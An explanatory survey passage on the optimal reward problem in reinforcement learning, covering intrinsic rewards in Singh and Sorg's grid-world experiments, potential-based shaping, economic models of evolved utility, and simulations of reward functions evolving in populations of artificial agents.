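A fitness-based reward function can distinguish only between satiated and hungry. The best reward function overall also rewards the agent when a box is half-open, which happens on the step just after the agent opens it. In the step condition, this reward is −0.01, which still works as an incentive because the agent receives −0.05 in other hungry situations.

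The first 10,000 steps show why that difference helps. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent receives −0.01 on every step, whatever it does. Its value estimates for all actions sink towards −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so it has no reason to prefer opening a box to walking into a wall. Under the best reward, its estimates sink towards −5 if it never opens a box, and each box it opens adds 0.04 to its reward. It therefore learns the way to the boxes in its world and learns to open them, even though they are empty. When food arrives at step 10,000, it has little left to learn. The fitness curves in the 2009 paper fit this explanation. With the best reward, fitness rises at a nearly steady rate from step 10,000 onwards. With the fitness-based reward, it rises slowly at first and then faster, as the agent learns that boxes lead to food.

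The values for the satiated situations encourage a second habit. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, longer than the average walk between the boxes, so an agent that runs back and forth eats more than one that waits at a single box. The best reward function gives more reward for a meal when the other box is still open from an earlier visit, and agents that used it learned to run between the two. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed at one box until it closed. With some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open for even longer but ate less because they spent so much time opening boxes.

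Rewarding play accounts for only part of the benefit. The best fitness-based functions give a small negative reward for hunger. Since the agent's estimates begin near zero, every action it tries is slightly worse than estimated, so it moves on to actions it has not tried. A simpler fitness-based function that gives 0 for hunger does not have this effect, and it did much worse. The fair comparison is therefore with the best fitness-based function, which the best reward function also beat under both conditions.

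### A reward for water

In another experiment in the 2009 paper, the same grid always has food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by 1 on each step that the agent is not hungry. Drinking doesn't itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and his co-authors tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

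The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. If it was much larger than 0.04, the agent avoided thirst but ate too rarely.

Not every number in such a solution has a purpose. The best reward function gave 1.0 for being satiated and thirsty but only 0.5 for being satiated and not thirsty, which seems backwards. But the agent can't eat while thirsty, so it is satiated and thirsty only when thirst returns on the same step as the meal. Because this case is so rare, its reward had little effect on which function the search selected.

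### Foraging

The Boxes agent could learn where its food was, because the boxes stayed put. In the Foraging experiment from the 2010 article, the food's location changes, and the agent sees the food only when it stands on the same square. The world has nine squares in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. Once the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Each worm eaten adds 1 to fitness, over a life of 10,000 steps.

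This agent plans using a model of the world, which it builds by counting how often each action has led from one situation to another. At every step, it works out the best course of action according to the model. But the model includes only what the agent observes at the moment, so it leaves out which corridors the agent has searched since its last meal. The agent would need that information to work out where the worm might be.

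The reward function was a weighted sum of two features:

reward = β₁ × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second feature is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago, and 0.9 if it was ten. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change this agent's behaviour, so the search covered only the ratio of the weights and their signs. Singh and his co-authors averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

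| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Mean worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

With the fitness-based reward, the typical agent ate one worm in its lifetime. Until it eats its first worm, the agent has no reason to prefer any action and moves at random. Once it has eaten a worm at the end of, say, the top corridor, the plan with the highest estimated return is to go back there. But the worm is now elsewhere, and it can't return to the top corridor until the agent has eaten it somewhere else. Each failed trip lowers the estimated chance of food in the top corridor, but never to zero. The model also assumes that an action changes nothing until the agent has tried it, so even a small chance of food in the top corridor gives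 a higher estimated return than exploring the other corridors. The agent that acted at random ate about 56 times as many worms because it didn't get stuck this way.

The second feature breaks the loop. Repeating a recent trip brings less reward than taking a neglected action, so the agent works through the corridors one after another and returns to each in time. It caught nearly seven times as many worms as the random agent, although its model was no better at predicting where the worm was. The weight on eating still mattered, because without it the agent would have eaten a worm at its location only as a form of exploration. The agent had to keep exploring for its whole life because each worm it ate made its knowledge out of date, whereas in most applications of reinforcement learning designers want exploration to end as soon as possible.

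Sorg repeated the experiment over 200,000 steps with the same best weights. The agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.0060 for random action and about 0.000009 for the fitness-based reward. He also tested an agent that kept track of the corridor ends it had visited since its last meal and planned accordingly. It ate 0.1153 worms per step. The agent with the special reward ate about two thirds as much as this agent with better memory, which suggests that the reward was making up for a limitation of the agent.

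### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

In these experiments, the same search produced both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. The winning functions rewarded eating, but also opening empty boxes and taking neglected actions. Nothing in the search labeled rewards as intrinsic or extrinsic. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that the two differ only in how directly the rewarded activity contributes to fitness. An activity carries a primary reward to the extent that rewarding it raises fitness, given what the agent goes on to learn. Barto describes the result as a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic rewards.

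The experiments suggest that an activity has no fixed place on this continuum. In the constant condition, the agent opens a box one step before a meal. In the step condition, it may open a box 10,000 steps before its first meal, and an observer who watched only the first half of its life would call this play. Singh and his co-authors called the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for boxes intrinsic, although neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness by itself. The labels match how people ordinarily describe thirst and curiosity, which differ in how obviously they are linked to fitness.

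Barto compares the relation between intrinsic reward and evolutionary success to that between secondary and primary reward. Just as a click that has predicted food becomes rewarding within one rat's life, play became rewarding to animals because it had predicted offspring over many generations. The 2010 article adds that sex, though a more direct route to descendants than childhood play, also only predicts them, so strictly speaking all primary reward is only indirectly related to fitness.

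A psychologist could object that this answers a different question, because intrinsic motivation usually refers to a person's reasons for acting, regardless of how the species evolved. The continuum is compatible with that distinction between reasons. A student who solves puzzles for pay and one who solves them for fun may have different reasons, even if evolution made money-seeking and puzzle-solving attractive by equally indirect routes. The continuum does explain why a learning algorithm needs no separate machinery for curiosity.

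It also suggests why so many textbook cases of intrinsic reward depend on the agent's memory and expectations. Environments change from one generation to the next, but an animal's internal machinery stays much the same, so evolution can use it as a stable basis for reward. The second feature in the Foraging experiment is an example, since it depends on the agent's record of what it has done and would make sense in almost any maze. Singh and his co-authors don't define intrinsic reward by this dependence.

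### How far the experiments reach

The experiments used two worlds, one with 36 squares and the other with nine, and simple agents that kept their knowledge in tables. The results show that a reward for play can raise fitness and how it does so, but they give little idea of how large the benefit would be for an animal or a robot.

People also chose the features that the reward could use. Singh and his co-authors let the Boxes reward depend on the condition of the boxes so that it could encourage playing with them, and they designed the second Foraging feature because they could see that the agent would need to explore. When they write that intrinsic reward "emerges", they mean that the search gave these features a positive weight. The result is still informative because the search could have given them zero or negative weight, and because the right amounts were hard to guess. The thirst penalty,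 for example, worked only in a narrow range.

The same reservation applies to the division of labour between reward and learning. Agents learned the positions of the boxes within their lifetimes, as the theory predicts, but the Boxes reward functions could not depend on position, so the experiment did not test the alternative of encoding positions in the reward. That alternative would probably have done worse anyway, since a reward for one corner is of no use when the boxes move between lifetimes.

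The most serious practical obstacle is the computation that exhaustive search requires. Testing 54,000 reward functions on 200 lives of 20,000 steps takes 216 billion simulated steps for a single setting of α and ε. The number of candidates multiplies with every new situation. A set of 54,000 functions allows fewer than five values for each of seven situations, and adding three more situations with five values apiece would make the search 125 times as long. The researchers had already narrowed the values by hand, based on earlier runs. They didn't claim to have found the true optimum, and said it was enough for their argument that some reward functions did better than others.

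The experiments tested a list of candidate reward functions and picked the best, whereas natural selection has to reach a reward function through small changes, each of which must survive. The experiments show that selection would favour a reward for play if one arose, but not how likely one is to arise.

A reward function can also fit one learning algorithm and its settings too closely. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and found signs of the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. In the optimal reward problem, a close fit to the agent is the aim. This does no harm in animals, because their reward and learning systems evolve together, but an engineer who switches to a new algorithm may find that the old reward function no longer helps.

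Sutton and Barto's textbook advises that the reward signal should tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved." The winning reward functions break this rule because they reward the agent for opening boxes or varying its actions. Singh and colleagues still think the rule is good advice for people who write rewards by intuition, since agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal and never reach the goal. They found their exceptions through an extensive search, judging every candidate by the final goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that the 2009 paper left open how best to carry out such a search, and later researchers tried evolving reward programs and adjusting rewards by gradient methods.

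## Why a limited agent can gain from a reward that differs from its designer's objective

In the Foraging experiment, a reward for neglected actions let a forgetful agent eat about two thirds as much as an agent with a better memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) treat this result as an example of a general effect. Designers normally use their own objective as an agent's reward and rarely question the choice. It is convenient because they don't have to find a second reward function, but Sorg and colleagues argue that it can hold back an agent that is too limited to pursue the objective well.

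A bounded agent has limits such as planning only a few steps ahead or relying on a faulty model of its world. Sorg admits in his thesis that it is not obvious that a different reward can help such an agent, since an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward will generally be bad at maximizing others. A different reward helps only if this particular agent can pursue it more easily and doing so serves the designer's objective.

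### Six agents

A designer chooses an agent's internal reward and its parameters. Sorg and colleagues use "parameters" to mean everything about the agent other than this reward, such as its learning rule and how far ahead it plans. They combine two ways of choosing the reward with three ways of choosing the parameters to get six agents.

| | Parameters the designer happens to prefer | Best parameters within the designer's limits | Best parameters with no limits |
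|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective as reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

The designer's objective scores all six agents, but only A, B and C use it as their reward. Most designers build A. If they tuned its parameters perfectly within their computing budget, they would get B. C can be any rule for turning a history of observations into actions, however much computation it needs.

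Moving right or down in the table never lowers the score, because each search includes the options of the one before it. So A does no better than B or D, B does no better than C or E, and no agent beats F. The table doesn't show whether D beats B, that is, whether it is better in practice to improve a mediocre agent's reward or its parameters.

C and F score the same. C already behaves as well as any agent could on the same observations, so a free choice of reward has nothing to add. (The 2010 paper words this as a conjecture about E and F, but its reasoning is about unbounded agents, and Sorg's thesis states it for those.)

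Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments E does strictly better than B, so a good reward closes part of the gap between B and C. Finding B or E exactly would require searching every agent the designer has the resources to build, so they compared A with an approximation of D. This comparison may overstate the benefit of a good reward, because better parameters alone might have improved A.

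### Rewards matched to limits

In the first of their five experiments, Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the Foraging world of nine squares and three corridors, but this time the agent could see the worm. From some squares, the agent has to plan eight steps ahead to reach a meal. If the worm is too far away for its plan to reach, the agent sees no difference between its actions and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues tested every planning depth from 0 to 9. At each depth, they searched for the best reward weights on eating and on neglected actions, then measured the result over 200,000 steps.

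At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can change its behaviour. At depths 8 and 9 it is effectively unbounded, and the designer's objective already produces the best behaviour. The special reward helped at the depths in between, where it made the agent search the corridors systematically until the worm came within range. At some depths it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

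The second experiment hid the worm, as in the 2010 Foraging results, and the same reward for neglected actions made up for poor memory rather than a short planning horizon. An agent that keeps track of the places it has searched does better still, but tracking them makes the planning problem much larger, so a designer might settle for the agent that needs less computation.

In the third experiment, the Dark Room, the worm alternates between two corners, and the shortest route between them runs through a dark room two squares long. The agent's location sensor gives the same reading on both squares. The agent's model is built on the assumption that the current reading contains everything relevant, so it predicts that an agent leaving the room will sometimes come out on the far side, whichever side it entered from. Under the designer's objective, the agent kept stepping in and out on the same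 side.

Here the reward could depend on how poorly the agent's model had recently predicted and on how rarely the agent had tried an action. The search settled on a heavy penalty for poor prediction, so the agent took the longer route. A small reward for rarely tried actions kept the agent from avoiding everything at the start, when its model was bad everywhere.

The fourth experiment replaced the room with a fan that blows the agent away from the worm. The agent's model treats the agent's movement as independent of the worm's position, which is false near the fan. Under the designer's objective, the agent tried to push through the wind. The table gives worms eaten per step in both worlds.

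| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on model error | Weight on rarely tried actions | Dark Room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's objective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
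| Best agent that takes the long way | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. This suggests that the weights are suited more to the agent's weakness, a model that fails in some places, than to the details of either map. But the test was small, with one agent and two worlds that the same researchers built.

The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem in which an arm with two links hangs from a fixed joint and a motor acts only on the middle joint. The designer wants the tip to swing above a line in as few steps as possible. The agent used Q-learning with approximate values, and Sorg and colleagues varied how finely it divided up the possible positions and speeds. The best internal reward was close to the tip's height minus 0.1 on each step, and it helped at every resolution except the coarsest. At many resolutions, using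 it helped more than refining the resolution did.

That reward would give a more skilful agent a reason to avoid the line. The tip's height ranges from −1 to 1, the line is at 0.5, and the experiment did not discount later reward. An agent able to hold the tip at 0.4 would collect 0.3 on every step it stayed there, and would earn more by never reaching the line.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

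Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for moving towards a goal but didn't punish it for moving away. Adding rewards of this sort to make a task easier is called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it without changing which policy is best.

Their method gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the ordinary reward R:

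R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A bicycle that circles back to where it started gains potential on one side of the circle and loses it again on the other. Over a run of T steps from state s₀ to state s_T, all the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a state with potential zero, or goes on so long that γᵀ vanishes, the new return G′ is the old return minus Φ(s₀). This changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

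If the three squares from the start to the cheese in the mouse's corridor have potentials equal to their correct values of 4.05, 4.5 and 5, the crumb gives a reward of 1 − 4.05 = −3.05, and each step towards the cheese, including the last, gives 0. Going to the cheese is still worth 3.05 more than going to the crumb. But after eating the crumb once, the mouse now has a negative estimate for going left, so it tries the other direction instead of going left forever, as it did before.

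Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for learners of this type, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with better estimates. The mouse behaves as though all its estimates on a square had started at that square's potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterizing all the reward changes that keep the best policies the same.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the agent will eventually find the best policy. For an agent that never will, the guarantee is a restriction. The potentials cancel along every sequence of states, whatever its probability, so they also cancel when the agent plans with a false model. The Dark Room agent plans without a depth limit, and its plan is already the best one under its model, so no choice of potentials would change it, except perhaps to break a tie. The penalty for poor prediction does change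 the plan, because the agent receives it on every visit and nothing later cancels it.

Shaping can fully correct for one permanent limit, which is that an agent stops planning after a few steps. If the agent's model is correct and it has no other weakness, the potential of the last state it considers can stand in for the rewards that come later. Sorg notes that the correction is perfect when the potentials equal the true values, although anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task. Planners that sample possible futures also make errors near the start of the plan, which a correction at the end can't always fix.

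Another of Sorg's experiments, Fish-or-Bait, shows that the best reward can reverse the designer's ranking. On a 6 by 6 grid, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. An agent that lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps can learn to fish but doesn't have enough time left to profit from it, so the best reward for these lifetimes strongly rewarded eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish.

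For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward was high for fish and strongly negative for worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. Sorg also tried adding the most helpful constant to the designer's own reward, which keeps the designer's ranking intact. Agents with that reward didn't switch to fishing until their lifetimes reached 40,000 steps.

### Charging for the search

None of these results account for the computation needed to find the reward. They show what *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls weak mitigation, meaning that a reward exists under which the agent does better than under the designer's objective. Strong mitigation is harder to achieve. It requires that an agent with a fixed computing budget do better by using part of it to find a good reward than by using all of it to pursue the designer's objective.

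Bratman and colleagues built agents in two parts. An inner agent plans its actions under its current reward function. A critic chooses that reward function and learns from the designer's objective which choices work well, either by trying a fixed list or by adjusting weights with a gradient method called PGRD. They measured processor time per decision, including the critic's, and compared these nested agents with ordinary planners.

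| Task | Where the nested agent did better |
|---|---|
| Small foraging grid, planning 3 to 11 steps ahead | Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
| Larger foraging grid, correct model supplied | Below about 8 milliseconds |
| Foraging with dark rooms, faulty model supplied | Below about 2 milliseconds |
| Both larger foraging worlds, model learned | At every setting tested |
| Taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger, correct model supplied | Below about 4 milliseconds |
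| Taxi, model learned | The nested agent did not do well |

In the small grid, the ordinary agent behaved optimally once it planned 11 steps ahead, so searching for a reward at that depth was wasted effort. In the taxi problem, the critic had to change the reward with the situation, in effect setting one subgoal after another. A critic that searched for a single reward function to use throughout did poorly.

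The largest test was the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions on the full board. The inner agent used UCT, a planner that simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The critic could reward it for holding particular squares. Each agent played 30,000 games in each of 12 trials against a fixed UCT opponent. With the deepest and most extensive planning tested, the nested agent needed nearly twice as much time per move as the ordinary planner with the same settings. But at equal time per move it won more games, because the learned reward let it play better with less planning.

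This is good evidence that the search can be worth the computing time it takes, but the ordinary planner carried nothing over from one game to the next, while the critic learned from thousands of games against the same opponent. Some of the critic's advantage may come simply from learning between games, and a fairer comparison would be with a planner that spent the same time learning a value function. The comparison also doesn't count the researchers' work in choosing which features the critic could use.

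Weak mitigation is useful only if someone or something can take on the work of searching for a good reward. Bratman and colleagues point out that a designer's search can be worthwhile if the agent then uses the reward for a long time. Natural selection spreads the search over generations, so an animal can be born with a reward function it could never have found in its own lifetime.

### Why people want food and sex as well as descendants

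Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reached a parallel conclusion in economics, where utility corresponds to reward. They treat evolution as a designer whose objective is successful descendants. If people fully understood the causes and probabilities in their world, a utility function that counted only descendants would do strictly better than one that also valued eating and sex. People would eat because eating helps them survive and reproduce.

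But people don't have that understanding, and evolution can't easily supply it. A mutation can make sex more or less attractive much more easily than it can produce someone who knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. A summary of what science knows about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels suspect that it would still guide people less well than their tastes do.

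In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. Accepting leads to success with probability p and rejecting with probability q. The agent receives imperfect signals about both and forms an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of accepting is worth an extra y, so it accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. The best y satisfies

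E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be indifferent between the two choices exactly when they are actually equally good on average. If it reads its signals correctly, the best y is 0 and it needs no preference for eating itself.

In one example, an agent knows p, its chance of success if it acts, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its chance of success if it doesn't act, q, is always one third, but the agent sees only a signal of q that is pure noise, and takes it at face value. With no taste for acting, the agent succeeds half the time. The best strength for that taste, y, is one third, which raises the success rate to about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste recovers a little under half of what the agent loses by not knowing q.

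A taste for an act corrects a mistake, so it needn't match the value of the act. People need no separate taste for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it. The urge to blink is so strong that nobody can hold out for long, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because people hardly ever have good information in favour of not blinking.

The same reasoning can explain temptation. Suppose that our ancestors judged the dangers of a hunt fairly well but were bad at judging whether famine was near. A strong taste for steak would send them on reckless hunts, and a weak one would let them pass up meat already in front of them. They would do better with a moderate taste for steak and some discomfort at seeing one and not eating it. They would feel the discomfort only when the food was present, so the decision to hunt would still depend mostly on what they knew. People who put the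 cashews back in the pantry before dinner may be avoiding the same discomfort.

### Habituation and comparison

If utility serves to steer a limited agent, the agent may also do better when its utility changes with experience. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, study a setting in which evolution favors making present utility depend on the agent's past experience. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use simulations to test two such dependences, people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives and their tendency to compare what they have with what they aspire to. Both habits make people less content, which raises the question of why people have them.

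Dubey and colleagues gave Q-learning agents a reward made of three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task. The second part subtracts Q, the agent's estimate of the value of the action it took, so an outcome the agent has come to expect gives less reward. The third part subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ. For each kind of environment, a search over the weights and ρ found the combination that earned the most task reward in a lifetime, which makes this an optimal reward problem.

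Agents with the expanded reward learned faster and earned significantly more than agents with r alone in a wide range of environments. Dubey and colleagues found that comparison helped by encouraging exploration. If ρ is 0.1, the agent receives −0.1 for an action that yields nothing, which pushes it towards untried actions, as the small penalty for hunger did in the Boxes world. Expectations helped the agent most where rewards were rare or the environment kept changing.

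The more successful agents were also less happy, if the reward f stands for momentary happiness, as Dubey and colleagues assume. Agents did badly when the aspiration level was too high, and when many options were nearly alike, they stayed dissatisfied without improving.

The formula also makes the agent less patient, because subtracting Q has the effect of dividing the discount factor γ by 1 + w₂. With w₂ at 1 and γ at 0.9, the mouse in the corridor would discount as though γ were 0.45, and would value the cheese barely more than the crumb. Unlike potential-based shaping, habituation can therefore permanently change which policy looks best.

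The simulations show that habituation and comparison can help a learner that explores by occasionally acting at random. The simulations are weaker evidence about people, who have other ways to explore, and they don't show that human discontent evolved because it helped in this way.

### Whether the benefit disappears

By definition, an agent with no limits gains nothing from a separate reward, since C already includes the best possible behaviour. Sorg and colleagues write that internal rewards have less opportunity to help as the set of available agents expands. But in their planning experiment, the benefit first rose from zero as the agent began to plan, and fell back to zero only near a planning depth of 8. A very weak agent may therefore gain more from a separate reward after it improves.

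Whether an agent is bounded also depends on its task. Planning eight steps ahead was enough to make an agent unbounded in a world of nine squares, and on Bratman's small grid an agent with more than 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better with the designer's objective. Real programs do stop being bounded in small, closed tasks like these.

Except in special cases, no known agent comes close to learning as well as possible. To do so, an agent would have to plan over everything it might still find out about its world, which Sorg notes is intractable in general. He also argues that the real world is too large for an agent to model or learn exactly. The animals in Samuelson and Swinkels's account are limited for much the same reason. In principle, then, some reward can nearly always do better than the designer's objective. How much better is uncertain for any agent outside a simulation, since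 the hardest test in these experiments was Othello, where the rules were fixed and the planner could simulate them perfectly.

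## Reward functions evolved in simulated populations

In the experiments described so far, researchers scored every candidate reward function and kept the best. In animals, a reward function spreads only through offspring that inherit it. Since about 1990, researchers have simulated populations that pass on reward functions in this way to find out whether useful ones evolve and what they reward.

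### What a simulated animal inherits

Suppose the corridor mouse's critic stores two numbers, 5 for cheese and 1 for a crumb. When the mouse has a child, the program copies both numbers with small random changes, perhaps to 4.8 and 1.1. The child's estimates start afresh, as in the earlier experiments. Most of these simulations work this way, though some also pass on part of the parent's policy.

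Selection works in one of two ways. The experimenter can score each life with a fitness function, as Singh and colleagues did, and copy the best scorers. Or the experimenter can set only the rules of birth and death, such as starvation at zero energy, and a reward function spreads if the agents that have it reproduce.

Nolfi and Floreano point out in *Learning and evolution* that evolution selects on only a single value for an agent's whole life, whereas a learner needs feedback as it acts. An inherited reward function can provide this feedback by turning what the agent senses into a reward signal. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that at least part of this mechanism must be innate. If an animal had to learn which outcomes are good, it would need a second evaluation to guide that learning, and if the second were also learned, it would need a third,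 and so on.

### Ackley and Littman's world

David Ackley and Michael Littman wanted to know whether an agent could learn with only natural selection as feedback. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), they describe a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls. Their agents reproduce and die according to their energy and health, and receive no external score.

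Each agent has two small neural networks, which compute outputs by weighting and adding numbers. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number rating its situation, using inherited weights that stay fixed during the agent's life. The action network determines where the agent moves. Its starting weights are also inherited, but learning changes them.

The reward signal is the change in the evaluation E from one step to the next:

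r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

The learning rule makes the last move more likely in similar situations if r is positive and less likely if r is negative. In a recent re-implementation, the input for a plant is 0.5 when it is four squares away, about 0.67 at three squares, 0.83 at two and 1 when adjacent. An agent whose evaluation network has a positive weight on this input gets a positive reward for each step towards a plant, so it learns to approach plants. An agent with a negative weight learns to avoid them and will probably starve.

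This signal has the same form as the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, but it isn't added to a task reward, so its total over the agent's life depends only on the first and last evaluations. The changes in evaluation can still guide the agent because its learning rule responds to each one separately and doesn't try to maximize their sum.

Ackley and Littman compared populations with both evolution and learning to populations with only one of them or neither. Those with both were the best at surviving to the end of the simulation. However, the paper gave few of the settings needed to repeat the work and had no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world with published code and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population. A trial ended when every agent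 had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination again came first, but it beat learning alone by only 60 steps. Learning helps even when nobody has selected the evaluations that guide it, probably because some agents get useful evaluations by chance and keep their population alive.

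Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow too few generations for good behaviour to evolve. The time limit also makes this a weak test of inherited rewards. According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, successful individuals in the original world lived for about 25,000 steps.

The learner's design also mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations with learning alone survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural populations with both learning and evolution.

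### When inherited evaluations stop mattering

Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. They tracked how quickly different genes changed, because selection removes most mutations in a gene that matters for survival. At first, selection preserved the genes that made agents evaluate plants highly and so learn to approach them. Later, it preserved the genes in the action network that sent newborn agents towards plants before they had learned anything.

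Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning can steer evolution without offspring inheriting what their parents learned. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection then favours descendants that need to learn less of it.

Once agents approached plants from birth, errors in their evaluations did less harm, so selection no longer removed these errors reliably. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. A population can therefore behave well while its inherited rewards deteriorate, which becomes dangerous if circumstances change and agents have to learn again. For the same reason, a biologist who inferred an animal's rewards from its good behaviour could be wrong.

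Batali and Grundy criticize a different feature of the experiment. The evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents reproduced and which died. Evolution therefore only had to produce a network that rated higher values of each as better.

Batali and Grundy's own agents lived in worlds of 16 states and got no such hint. In one world, each state was a string of four binary digits, and each of the four actions flipped one digit. A state with two 1s added 1 to fitness, a state with three or four subtracted 1, and the others added nothing. In some simulations, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning, but they also evolved systematic distortions, some of which led to better behaviour. This fits Sorg and colleagues' finding that a limited agent can gain from a reward that differs from its designer's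 objective. But evolution and learning did not work well together in every world, and the results depended heavily on the agents' design.

### Rewards for food and movement

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), agents move around a flat, walled space and eat by touching food. A child inherits its parent's reward weights with random mutations, along with 40 per cent of its parent's energy, but its policy starts at random. Its behaviour therefore can't become innate, so shielding can't occur in the way Ackley and Littman described.

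The reward at each step is

r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

The two weights stay fixed for life and begin near zero in the first generation. Eating adds 1 to the agent's energy. Being alive costs 0.001 per step, and movement costs extra. The chance of having a child rises with energy, to at most 4 in 10,000 per step. For an agent with energy e and age t, the chance of dying is

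h = 0.01 / (1 + 0.02 exp(0.2e)) + 0.0000002 exp(0.000004t)

The first term represents hunger and the second old age. A young agent with no energy has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying at each step, compared with about 1 in 44,000 at an energy of 50. Kanagawa and Doya ran five simulations of about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, in each of these worlds.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved weight for food | Evolved weight for movement |
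|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.001 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger space, same food supply | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller space, same food supply | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear direction |
| Food concentrated in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
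| Food patch that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The clearest result is that the reward weight for food became large and positive in every baseline run, even though the birth and death rules do not include reward. When Kanagawa and Doya simulated mutation without selection, the weights drifted in all directions.

The reward for movement is harder to explain. A negative weight makes sense because movement uses energy, but two of the five baseline runs evolved a large positive one. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that it gives newborn agents a reason to explore before they have found any food. The learning schedule supports this, since agents update their policies only once every 1,024 steps, or about six times in an average life. The same reward would make an experienced forager waste energy, so they propose letting rewards change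 between childhood and adulthood.

They attribute the lack of change in the two easy worlds to weak selection, because agents there find food whatever their rewards. But agents in the smaller space lived about 19 times as long as baseline agents, so there were fewer births and fewer chances for the weights to mutate. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food. When this food provided only 0.2 units of energy, its reward weight evolved to be negative in some runs and positive in others. A negative weight may help an agent concentrate on better food. When the second food was poisonous and took energy away, agents in most runs still evolved a positive reward for it, though a smaller one than for normal food. The population survived anyway. If animals evolved in a similar way, some of their minor likes and dislikes may be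 historical accidents that provide no benefit.

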